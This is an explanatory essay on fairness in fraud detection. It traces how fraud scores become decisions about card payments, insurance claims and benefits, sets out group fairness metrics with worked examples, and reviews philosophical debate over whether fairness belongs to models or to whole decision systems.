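# Socio-technical fairness in fraud detection: how the use of a model's scores decides who is harmed

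## How a fraud score becomes a decision about a customer

Fraud detection means finding payments, insurance claims, benefit claims and account applications that rely on deception. Banks, insurers and public agencies receive too many payments, claims and applications to examine each by hand, so many use a statistical model trained on past cases. The model gives each new case a fraud score, a number indicating how likely it is to be fraudulent. The organisation picks a threshold, and any case that scores above it becomes an alert. A person then reviews the case, or the organisation acts on it immediately, for instance by refusing a payment.

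Card fraud in the United Kingdom came to 3.78 million cases and £594.9 million in losses in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the trade body UK Finance compiles from its member banks' returns. Banks stopped a further £1.33 billion. Fraud controls also stop some honest customers, and a model may flag more genuine payments, or miss more fraud, for one sex, age group or nationality than for another. Most work on algorithmic fairness compares rates of this kind. The wider socio-technical approach treats people, organisations and technology as one system, so it examines the model together with its thresholds, rules, staff, customer procedures and appeals. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to payments, where a score goes through many steps before it affects anyone.

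### One card payment, from score to label

Suppose that a cardholder who mostly buys groceries in person orders a €600 fridge from a foreign website. Software first turns the payment record into features, such as the number of payments on the card in the last hour, and the model turns these features into a score. In the systems that *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes from its authors' work at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, the score lies between 0 and 1 and usually stands for the probability of fraud given the features. The fridge payment will score fairly high. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, the French body that monitors payment fraud, gives almost the same example of a risky transaction, a large online payment abroad by someone who makes small payments in shops. The merchant may also run its own checks, and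 card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard, which handle the payments of many banks, can pass a score to the cardholder's bank, which may adjust its own assessment.

A fraud score affects a customer only when someone attaches an action to it. At Feedzai's clients, rules written by experts map the score and the payment's features to one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. One rule might accept every payment with a score under 0.5, while another sends any payment above a certain amount to review. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies. Two payments with the same score can therefore lead to different actions, and examining only the model would not reveal why.

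A bank's options include approving the payment, holding it while analysts run checks, or asking for extra verification, such as a confirmation in the bank's app. European rules let a bank skip this verification for payments it rates as low risk, so a low score already spares some customers an inconvenience that others face. Verification does not stop every thief, since criminals talk people into handing over their one-time passcodes, as UK Finance reports.

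*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes how retail banks review fraud alerts. Most alerts go first to the customer as a message on their phone. If the customer does not answer, or the payment does not qualify for the automated route, the alert goes to a specialist, who checks other data and may call the account holder. Specialists have limited time, so the bank drops the alerts they cannot reach or leaves them in a backlog. In busy periods, the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of the team's capacity.

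The harsher actions are declining the payment and freezing the card. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) separates two stages of detection. Real-time detection has only basic information about the transaction, and banks tune it to avoid blocking genuine payments, which lets a large part of the fraud through. After the payment has gone through, a slower stage uses the card's history to raise more accurate alerts. Human investigators check these and block the card if they confirm fraud. Aparício and colleagues explain that an analyst who finds fraud can also blacklist the email address or card, and the system will then decline any later payments from it. If the analyst was wrong about the fridge, the cardholder's next purchase will be declined too.

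The bank's final record of a transaction depends on whether the customer reports a mistake. If a thief ordered the fridge and the bank approved the payment, the cardholder will probably notice and dispute it. The bank then reverses the payment, and the merchant or the merchant's bank bears the loss. This reversal, called a chargeback, supplies the label of fraud or genuine that the bank later uses to train and test the model. If the cardholder ordered the fridge and the bank declined the payment, there is nothing to reverse, so the record will show the mistake only if the customer answers the alert or complains and somebody corrects it.

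Fraud labels are less reliable than they appear. Shen and Kurshan point out that fraud in a dropped alert is never labelled as fraud. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, add that some fraud is discovered much later or never, and the French Observatory for the Security of Payment Means lists unfair disputes by customers among the kinds of fraud that banks face. The bank's own choices also affect which transactions get labelled. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the system raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and each one is investigated and labelled, so the bank learns most about the people it already suspected.

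### Accounts, insurance claims and benefits

The same steps occur outside payments, but at a different pace and with harm to different people. When a bank scores an application for a new account, it has little or no history of the applicant, and it can open the account, ask for more documents or refuse. The victim of this kind of fraud is often someone other than the applicant. UK Finance counted 103,171 cases in 2025 in which a criminal opened or took over a card account in somebody else's name. A genuine applicant whom the bank refuses loses the whole account, whereas the fridge buyer lost one purchase and could perhaps have used another card.

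An insurer scores a claim after the fire or accident. The claimant waits for the money while an investigator goes through the papers, which can take weeks. The insurer may then pay in full, pay less, refuse, or cancel the policy. Insurance has no equivalent of the cardholder who reports a fraudulent charge, so the label marking a claim as fraudulent or not is usually the investigator's own finding.

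A benefit agency scores people who apply for support or already receive it. An alert can lead to a demand for documents or a suspension of payments, and a finding of fraud can lead to a repayment order, a penalty or a prosecution. Claimants cannot switch to another provider. The agency also decides which cases are labelled as fraud, and it labels only the cases it chose to investigate. A mistaken finding that nobody appeals therefore looks the same in the data as a correct one.

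### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare. Fraudulent payments made up 0.0337% of French card transactions by number in 2023, or about one in 3,000, according to the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means. Across the European Economic Area the share was lower, between 0.014% and 0.016% in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. The share of cases in a group that are fraudulent is the group's base rate, and when it is low, accuracy is a useless measure. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues give the example of a set of payments with 3% fraud, in which a program that flags nothing is right 97% of the time. At the French rate, the same program would be right more than 99.96% of the time.

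Three other rates say more. The detection rate (also recall, or true positive rate) is the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are in fact fraudulent. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, they are linked by a simple formula:

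precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The first term is the fraud that the system catches, and the second is the genuine payments that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model catches 75% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine payments. At the French base rate, 337 of every million payments are fraudulent, and the model flags about 253 of them. It also flags about 2,999 of the 999,663 genuine ones. Precision is then just under 8%, so the model flags about twelve genuine payments for every fraudulent one. At a base rate of 0.015%, in the middle of the European range, precision falls below 4%.

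False alerts outnumber true ones because there are so many more genuine payments than fraudulent ones, not because the model is especially poor. For half of the alerts to be right at the French fraud rate, with the model still catching 75% of fraud, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.025%, or one genuine payment in 4,000. A bank can lower the rate that far by raising the threshold, but it will then catch less fraud, so where it sets the threshold is a choice about who bears the errors. In their tests, Kamalaruban and colleagues set the threshold at five false alerts for every true one, a precision of about 17%.

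### Two kinds of harm

A false alert can cause service harm, in which a bank, insurer or agency checks, delays, blocks or accuses a genuine customer. Protection harm affects people whose losses to fraud the organisation misses or does not refund. Kamalaruban and colleagues group the usual fairness measures by these two harms, placing differences in detection rate under protection and differences in false positive rate and precision under quality of service. They also weight detection by the amount of money involved, because a bank may catch the same share of frauds against men and women but miss the most expensive frauds against one group.

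In hiring or lending, it is reasonably clear which decision a person wants, but in fraud detection it depends on who made the payment. Cardholders want their own payments to go through without a flag and a thief's payments to be flagged as soon as possible. Kamalaruban and colleagues give this as their main reason for caution in choosing a fairness measure. A group whose payments the bank seldom flags may be getting smooth service or too little protection from fraud, and the flag rate alone is not enough to determine which.

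Some customers resist a fraud flag that would protect them. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, so asking customers whether they made the payment does not help. UK Finance notes that victims of investment scams, who believe in the payee, tend to go ahead despite warnings.

How much a missed fraud harms a customer depends on whether the customer gets the money back. British banks refund almost all card fraud, and in the first year of the United Kingdom's reimbursement rules for authorised fraud, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules cover. In the European Economic Area, the EBA and ECB report that users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 and around 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud. Their share of card losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The same model error can therefore leave one customer with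 an afternoon of phone calls while another loses the money. Service harm also varies, though a false positive rate counts every wrongly declined payment equally. Kamalaruban and colleagues observe that wrongly declining a payment for essential goods can have immediate and serious consequences, while declining one for a luxury is mostly a nuisance.

Figures for fraud are also much easier to find than figures for the honest customers affected by fraud prevention. UK Finance's headline figures for 2025 are £1.28 billion stolen, 4.06 million confirmed cases and £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud prevented, none of which includes genuine payments that banks stopped by mistake.

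The argument that a flag is neither good nor bad is weaker outside payments. When someone applies for an account or a benefit, an alert protects the owner of a stolen identity or the taxpayer. An honest applicant gains nothing from it and is better off unflagged, much as in lending.

### Comparing groups

A group fairness metric compares one such rate between groups. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) follows the common division of these metrics into three families. A denotes the group, Y = 1 a fraudulent payment, Y = 0 a genuine one, and D = 1 a payment that the system flags. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system flags a payment in group a.

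Equal flag rates (demographic parity, or independence) require that

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

whatever the true state of the payments. This suits cases where a flag is plainly bad news. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting unreliable labels, uses it as the main fairness criterion on the Bank Account Fraud dataset, a public set of synthetic account applications. For card payments it makes less sense, because if thieves target one group more than another, equal flag rates will tend to leave the targeted group with less of its fraud caught.

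Equal error rates (equalised odds, or separation) compare like with like:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, the condition requires equal false positive rates across groups, and when y = 1, it requires equal detection rates, so it covers one form of service harm and one form of protection harm. Equality of opportunity is a looser version that requires only equal detection rates.

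Equal precision (predictive parity) starts from the alert instead:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Under predictive parity, an alert is equally likely to be right whichever group the customer belongs to. The stricter condition of sufficiency also requires that the unflagged payments of both groups contain the same share of fraud.

When base rates differ between two groups, a system cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across them unless it raises no false alerts or catches no fraud. This follows from the formula for precision, because if d and f are the same in both groups, the group with the smaller b must have the lower precision. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, traces this conflict to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017).

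The rarity of fraud also makes unequal error rates easy to miss. If a bank wrongly flags 0.2% of men's genuine payments and 0.4% of women's, the difference is only 0.002, although women's payments are wrongly flagged twice as often. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the larger rate, which gives 0.5 in this example. They applied this measure to models trained on two sets of synthetic card payments, in what they describe as the first published bias audit of transaction fraud models, and counted any gap above 0.05 as significant. When the models produced five false alerts for every true one overall, detection rates were similar for men and women. The gaps in false positive rate and precision seemed negligible before the division but were significant after it. When each sex had its own threshold, set to give five false alerts per true one within that group, a gap in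 detection also appeared on one of the two datasets. Because the data are synthetic, these results are better evidence of how the measures behave than of how banks treat women and men.

An invented bank puts the three tests side by side. It has two groups of customers, A and B, and one threshold for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 800 | 200 |
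| Genuine payments flagged | 2,400 | 600 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 600 | 150 |
| Flag rate | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |

Group B is a quarter of the size of group A, but the rates in every row are the same for both groups, so the model passes all three tests. It can pass all three because the base rate is also the same in both groups, at about 0.1%. At a precision of 20%, four out of five alerts are for genuine payments, 2,400 in group A and 600 in group B. The counts show only how many payments fall on each side of the threshold, not how soon the bank released any of those 3,000 payments or whether it released them at all.

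## The argument that fairness belongs to the decision system and not to the model

An audit of the invented bank's model alone would find only that its error rates were equal, but the customers it wrongly flagged would care more about what the bank did next. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that a prediction model cannot properly be called fair or unfair in itself, because fairness belongs to the whole decision system, meaning the prediction together with whatever turns it into an action.

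### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that fairness concerns consequences for people's lives. On this view, a bank treats a group of customers unfairly through its actions, such as refusing their payments more often without good reason.

A model's predictions affect people only through the decisions made with them. Scantamburlo and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that American judges consult when they decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) discusses these figures at length. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that the scores caused no racial discrimination until judges used them.

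The remaining premise is that one prediction can feed different decisions. Take a bank that earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank does best to lend when

p × α − (1 − p) × β > γ, that is, when p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose a bank earns α = €10 on a repaid loan, loses β = €100 on a default, and could earn γ = €2 by investing the money elsewhere. It then lends to anyone whose probability of repayment is above 92.7%. If the return on other investments rises to €5, the cut-off moves to 95.5%, and the bank refuses an applicant at 94% whom it would previously have accepted, although neither the model nor its prediction for this applicant has changed. A decision rule that is fair at one cut-off may be unfair at another, and researchers already use this to repair unfair systems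 by changing the thresholds without changing the model.

Two of these premises are facts about how organisations use scores, and they show that nobody can work out from the model alone how a group of customers will fare. The stronger conclusion, that a model by itself cannot be unfair, also requires the claim that fairness concerns only consequences, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them, or by refusing out of prejudice to believe what they say. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention both positions but leave them for another discussion.

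### Who owes what to whom

Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish two roles, the prediction-modeler and the decision-maker. Different departments or companies often fill these roles. For example, a software firm may build a fraud model while a bank's experts write the rules for using its scores.

The decision-maker chooses which groups to compare, which fairness metric suits the setting, and how much profit or fraud detection to give up for fairness. These are judgements about values and the business, and the modeler usually lacks both the information and the authority to make them. The decision-maker must therefore tell the modeler what to predict and which groups matter.

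The modeler should give the bank probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions, because a modeler who does not know the bank's costs cannot sensibly make those decisions. The modeler should also report, for each group separately, how well the model performs and how to convert its scores into probabilities. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of fraud in group A but 60% in group B, and a bank that did not know this would unintentionally hold group B's customers to a harsher standard. Finally, the bank needs the distribution of probabilities within each group to calculate how many people a given threshold would flag.

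Scantamburlo and colleagues place the final responsibility for fair decisions on the decision-maker, and they describe their list of deliverables as a minimum. The list is too short for fraud detection because it stops at the organisation's decision. A fraud alert is often only the start of the customer's trouble, and two groups can be treated very differently afterwards.

### From a false alert to lasting harm

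Consider only genuine customers. A customer in group g suffers lasting harm, in the simple case, if the bank flags the payment, fails to clear it on checking and so blocks it, and then never puts the mistake right. Each event can happen only if the one before it has happened, so the definition of conditional probability gives

P(lasting harm | g) = P(flagged | g) × P(not cleared | flagged, g) × P(not put right | blocked, g)

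No assumption of independence is needed. The flagging term is the false positive rate, the only one of the three terms that testing the model measures. Two groups can have the same false positive rate but very different products of the three terms.

Suppose the invented bank asks every flagged customer for extra verification through its app. This clears 90% of group A's wrongly flagged payments but only 60% of group B's, perhaps because fewer of group B's customers have a recent phone. The bank blocks the rest, and complaints then resolve 75% of the wrongful blocks in group A and 50% in group B.

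| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,400 | 600 |
| Cleared by extra verification | 2,160 | 360 |
| Blocked | 240 | 240 |
| Blocked per 10,000 genuine payments | 3 | 12 |
| Put right after a complaint | 180 | 120 |
| Never put right | 60 | 120 |
| Never put right per 10,000 genuine payments | 0.75 | 6 |

The bank blocks 240 genuine payments in each group, but group B makes only a quarter as many payments, so its rate is four times as high. The equal counts may look even-handed in a monthly report. The complaints stage doubles the gap, so a genuine payment from group B is eight times as likely as one from group A to end in lasting harm, although the model flags genuine payments from both groups at the same rate. The eightfold gap is the product of the ratios at each stage, which are 1 for flagging, 4 for verification and 2 for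 complaints.

A worse model can also be part of a more even system. If B's false positive rate were 0.6%, the model would wrongly flag 1,200 of B's payments. With 95% of them cleared, the bank would block 60, or 3 per 10,000, the same as A's rate. B's customers would still face twice as many checks. That would matter little if a check were one tap on a phone, but a great deal if it were an interview with a benefits investigator. And if B's complaints still succeeded only half the time, B's rate of lasting harm would be twice A's.

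The formula also helps to compare remedies. To equalise lasting harm through the model alone, the bank would have to cut B's false positive rate to an eighth, from 0.3% to 0.0375%. It could do that by raising B's threshold, but it would then miss more of the fraud committed against B's customers. Alternatively, it could give customers without the app another way to verify a payment, and handle B's complaints as well as it handles A's. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) criticises researchers for assuming that fairness and accuracy must conflict, because they then overlook cases where the two go together. Better verification for group B would be such a case, because the bank would make fewer errors by stopping fewer honest customers, and would also narrow the gap between the groups.

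The chain is still a simplification. It leaves out the burden of the check and how long a block lasts. It also treats each payment as separate, whereas a wrongly blacklisted card can lead to further refusals. Finally, it covers only service harm, and a verification step lenient enough to clear nearly every honest customer may also let more thieves through.

### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, drawing on science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice. Abstraction, the programmer's habit of considering only a component's inputs and outputs, works well for software. But they argue that it leads people to look for fairness in the component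 itself, and that anyone who does so will fall into one or more of five traps.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if a court uses the recommended thresholds, but judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, so the guarantee may fail. In a bank, the part left out of the model could be the backlog of alerts that specialists have no time to examine. If the bank holds those payments in the meantime, the customers it can't reach by automated message will wait longest, and the model's error rates don't measure that delay.

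A tool built for one setting can fail in another, a problem Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, where the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the electricity. A fraud model can fail in the same way, because the share of losses that customers bear varies widely between countries. If a banking group set its balance between false alerts and missed fraud in a country with generous refunds, then used the same balance where victims bear the loss themselves, it would give those victims too little protection.

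The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Law often looks at procedure as well as outcome. For example, firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for poor work may be legal, though the person loses the job either way. If two honest benefit claimants each lose a month's money, their cases count the same in every error rate, even if one got a letter giving the reason and time to answer it and the other found out at a cash machine.

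New tools also change how the people around them behave, and Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee this the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion on their work. Similarly, a fraud analyst who used to release a payment after a convincing phone call may hesitate once the screen shows a score of 0.95, particularly if a manager counts how many overruled alerts turn out to be fraud.

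The last is the solutionism trap, the failure to notice that the best remedy may involve no new technology. If many people misreport their income because a benefits form is confusing, a clearer form could prevent more wrong payments than a model that scores claimants. A developer who starts with the model is unlikely to ask whether the agency needs one.

These traps are warnings, not a method, and one can object that every analysis leaves something out, and so does the chain formula. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and concede that including everyone and everything that touches a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask analysts to put at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human response, inside the boundary of the analysis, and to state where that boundary lies when they claim that a system is fair.

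### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Selbst and colleagues used the phrase "category error" for attempts to apply fairness to technology apart from its social setting. Narayanan (2025) builds a broader criticism on this idea in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* People who ask whether an algorithm can be fair may be asking about its statistical properties. That question can be answered, but the answer has little bearing on who is harmed. They may instead be asking about the overall system, which matters but can't be judged by studying the algorithm. The error is to treat an answer to the statistical question as an answer about the system.

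He also thinks that comparing groups is too narrow an aim. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative and separates them from comparative ones, in which people object that they were treated worse than others. The invented bank could close its eightfold gap by neglecting A's complaints and verification until A also suffered 6 cases of lasting harm per 10,000 genuine payments. Group A would then have 480 unresolved cases instead of 60 and nobody would be better off, yet comparing the groups would reveal nothing wrong.

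Welfare fraud is one of Narayanan's main examples. Agencies have used automated systems to accuse people based on flawed data and given them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the government. He traces such cases to missing procedural protections, above all explanation and appeal. Organisations resist these protections because they require staff, and saving on staff was a major reason for automating.

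Narayanan's alternative is to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", a term he takes from Vogl and colleagues. By bureaucracy he means any organisation, public or private, in which senior people set policy and front-line staff apply it to cases. Traditional officials seldom state their goals in advance, and work them out while choosing between concrete policies. A machine-learning system needs an explicit objective from the start, and the job of writing it may fall to engineers who have no authority to decide what a benefits agency is for. Front-line staff can also recognise a case that the rules did not foresee, while a model will apply its decision boundary to it as usual. Narayanan wants researchers to measure what these arrangements cost, including human review and appeals, which he has seldom seen anyone quantify. A fraud model that is slightly more accurate but harder to explain could slow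 each review enough to cancel the gain.

His best evidence that a score's effect depends on its users comes from Kentucky, where courts introduced a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. White defendants benefited more than black defendants. Stevenson (2018), whom he quotes, attributes this to differences between judges, which an audit of the scores would have missed. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than those in racially mixed urban areas, and within any one county the increases in release were similar for both groups.

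Narayanan's charge of a category error is still stronger than his evidence supports. He lists cases in which the algorithm was a large part of the trouble. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program after finding gender bias in it, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He replies that such cases are few and that companies and governments acted only under public or legal pressure. But he also stands by an earlier view, from a textbook he co-wrote, that equal error rates are a meaningful measure and that all fairness metrics are "at best diagnostics" of a discriminatory system. A metric that can help diagnose unfairness must have some connection with it. It is more defensible to say that model metrics give partial evidence about a system, which people often mistake for complete evidence. That claim fits better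 with Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), who include Narayanan. They list the possibility that good predictions will not lead to good decisions among the recurring shortcomings of decisions based on prediction.

### Can a prediction be unjust before anyone acts on it?

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that models themselves can be unfair, not only the decisions based on them. They propose that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. They argue that sensors, censuses and medical research all tend to work better for better-off people, which helps to keep disadvantaged people disadvantaged, so anyone who builds a model has a reason to counteract this pattern. In their view, the wrong is greater when the underperformance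 was avoidable, when it stems from past injustice, and when a powerful body such as a state endorses the model.

A fraud model might perform badly on recent migrants because its developers trained it almost entirely on customers with long account histories, even though another inexpensive source of data would have fixed this. If analysts caught every resulting mistake within a minute, Scantamburlo and colleagues would see almost no unfairness, because the mistakes would barely affect customers. Lazar and Stone would criticise the model regardless of its later effects.

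Lazar and Stone have practical reasons for judging a model separately from the decisions made with it. An agency argues in a circle if it defends a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it and then judges the prediction by the decisions. Engineers who tune a model until it produces what they consider a just society would also be making policy that nobody elected them to make. But a fraud model has no false positive rate until someone decides on a threshold. Lazar and Stone answer that developers should test the model over a range of reasonable thresholds. This works, but it partly concedes the opposing view, because which thresholds are reasonable depends on whether a flag leads to a text message or a frozen account.

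The dispute is smaller than it seems. Lazar and Stone agree that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of the model itself. A fraud model in use nearly always leads to some action, so if it performs avoidably badly for migrants, the result will be extra checks or missed fraud, and both sides would tell the bank to fix it. The disagreement is also partly about words. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that Kuppler and colleagues (2022) use "fairness" for the statistical properties of predictions and "justice" for the allocation of goods by decisions, and Beigang (2022) separates predictive from allocative fairness. In either vocabulary, a model can be fair while the decisions based on it are wrong.

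*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different even though both track patterns of crime, spread their harms unevenly between groups and operate in an unjust society. According to the paper, no existing theory of fairness, including predictive justice, can fully explain the difference, and unequal harm is especially troubling when forecasts rely on crime data shaped by past injustice. Fraud detection can raise a similar problem. One claimant might be flagged because two documents in the file contradict each other, and another because investigators have long suspected people from that claimant's neighbourhood. Even if the two kinds of flag had identical error rates and effects, many people would object more to the second. If they are right, the fairness of a flag depends on the evidence behind it as well as its consequences.

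### Which statistics matter, and to what

Other philosophers ask which of the statistical criteria have anything to do with fairness. Their answers matter for the chain formula because it begins with a false positive rate.

Long argues that a difference in false positive rates is not unfair in itself. In his example, a teacher marks papers for two classes, and 80% of the B grades in each class are correct. Twenty papers in one class deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives two of them a B, an error rate of 10%. The other class has more weak papers and only ten that deserve an A, and four of those wrongly get a B, an error rate of 40%. In Long's view, a good student in the weaker class can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the class, because the teacher applied the same standard to everyone and the gap comes from the different mix of papers.

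A fraud score is calibrated if a given score means the same probability of fraud in both groups. If thieves targeted group B's cards more often than group A's, Long's reasoning implies that a calibrated score with a single threshold would also produce a higher false positive rate for group B. To remove the gap, the bank would have to let through payments in group B that it would stop in group A at the same risk. For Long, fairness means setting thresholds that reflect how bad each kind of error is for the people it affects.

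This supports the case for looking at the whole system. A wrongly flagged payment at the invented bank has a 2.5% chance of ending in lasting harm in group A and a 20% chance in group B, so a false alert harms B's customers far more on average. By Long's own standard, a single threshold may be unfair even though the score is perfectly calibrated. But his point about the mix of cases still applies to the later steps. A lower clearance rate does not prove unfair treatment, since B's genuine payments might look more like fraud on closer inspection. The bank has to find out why 40% of them remain uncleared, because the reason could instead be that the check requires a phone that B's customers lack.

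Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further. He examines eleven criteria and concludes that none, except perhaps calibration, is a necessary condition of fairness, because a plainly fair and optimal predictor can violate all the others at once, even when the groups have equal base rates. His example uses coin flips. A version with insurance claims, simpler than his, shows how error rates can part company without any difference in base rates:

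| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a high score | 100, each with an 82% chance of fraud | 100, each with a 55% chance |
| Claims with a low score | 900, each with a 2% chance | 900, each with a 5% chance |
| Expected fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 |
| False positive rate if the insurer flags scores above 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 82% | 55% |
| Precision | 82% | 55% |

Every score here is the true probability of fraud, and a tenth of the claims in each group are fraudulent, but the insurer wrongly flags honest people in group B two and a half times as often as those in the other group. The same disparity would be unobjectionable if the claims were coins and each score were a coin's chance of landing heads.

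But people make claims, and the insurer may find group B's claims harder to assess because it collects less information about that group or designed its forms for group A. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden in which Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Heitz also co-wrote the argument about decision systems. Lazar and Stone make the related point that Hedden's idealised case, with no background injustice and nothing at stake, leaves out what makes unequal performance objectionable. Whether the gap in the table is unfair depends on its cause, which the table doesn't show.

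Even calibration is a disputed criterion of fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that fairness does not require it, because in ordinary hiring nobody takes a lack of calibration to entail unfair bias, and algorithms should not face a different standard. Long thinks calibration is necessary when thresholds are properly set, but not sufficient, because a calibrated score can be used in an unfair procedure or be needlessly inaccurate for everyone. Hedden notes that people may put a perfectly fair predictor to "blatantly nefarious uses". He disagrees with Scantamburlo and colleagues about whether the word "fair" applies to predictions, but on either view a bank could not defend its treatment of customers by citing the model's test results.

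### Developers and diagnostics

If a model cannot be unfair, a vendor might seem able to excuse itself by saying that the model was only an input and the client made the decision. Narayanan describes a repeated pattern in which vendors promise full automation to sell a tool and, once errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

The argument about decision systems does not support that excuse. Scantamburlo and colleagues say that their list of deliverables is not meant to limit developers' responsibility, and the list includes information that only developers are likely to have, such as how the meaning of a score differs between groups. A vendor that advertises a fair model is also making a claim about results, and Selbst and colleagues show that such a claim holds only if clients use the scores as expected. It is inconsistent for a vendor to take credit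 for fair results and disown unfair ones.

It is sensible to divide the blame by knowledge and control. The invented bank's model flags both groups equally, and the bank runs the app and the complaints desk, so the bank is responsible for the eightfold gap. If the vendor had known that its scores overstated the risk for group B and kept quiet, it would share the blame for any wrongful blocks that followed. The bank would still bear some of that blame if it had never asked for results by group.

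Group metrics still have a modest but useful role. Hedden allows that violating one of the criteria he rejects may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, which is close to Narayanan's view of metrics as diagnostics. On this middle view, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but an audit shouldn't end just because it finds no gap. The invented bank's model passes all three tests, yet group B suffers lasting harm at eight times the other group's rate. In the reversed version, where B's false positive rate is doubled, the same tests would have indicated a problem with wrongful blocks, even though these were equally common in both groups. An auditor would have judged both cases correctly by also checking the share of alerts cleared and the share of complaints resolved in each group.

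## Training labels, biased data and attempts to correct the model

All the rates in such an audit depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent. This was known for the invented bank because its figures were made up, but a real organisation has only its labels. If those labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a model trained on them will learn the error, and testing it on the same labels will not reveal it.

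### Where labels come from

| Label | How the organisation gets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | A cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it | Thefts the cardholder never notices, and all blocked payments |
| Customer report | A victim contacts the bank or answers its message | Victims who are ashamed, still trust the thief or cannot get through |
| Analyst verdict | An employee examines an alert | Fraud that raised no alert, and analysts' mistakes that nobody contests |
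| Benefit refusal | An official rejects or cuts a claim | Wrong claims that nobody checked, and the difference between a lie and a slip |

Chargebacks and customer reports depend on customers noticing fraud and complaining about it. Suppose thieves steal equally often from two groups of cardholders, but one group finds the bank's phone line hard to use. The bank will record less fraud against that group, a model trained on the records will rate the group's payments as safer, and more thefts from the group will go through. The group suffers protection harm, which testing the model on the bank's own records would miss because those records also count the unreported thefts as genuine payments.

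Training labels taken from analyst verdicts and benefit refusals depend on the staff who made those decisions. Rotterdam trained a welfare fraud model, used from 2018 to 2021, on its known past cases. According to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, human bias had heavily influenced those cases. They argue that the city could have found the problem before it used the model by checking the list of inputs against the history of Dutch welfare policy.

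### Selective labels

When a bank refuses to open an account, it never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the bank's decisions determine which cases get a true label. According to *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024), organisations commonly either drop such cases from the next training set or record the decision as the label. If the decisions were biased, both practices can widen the gaps between groups in later models.

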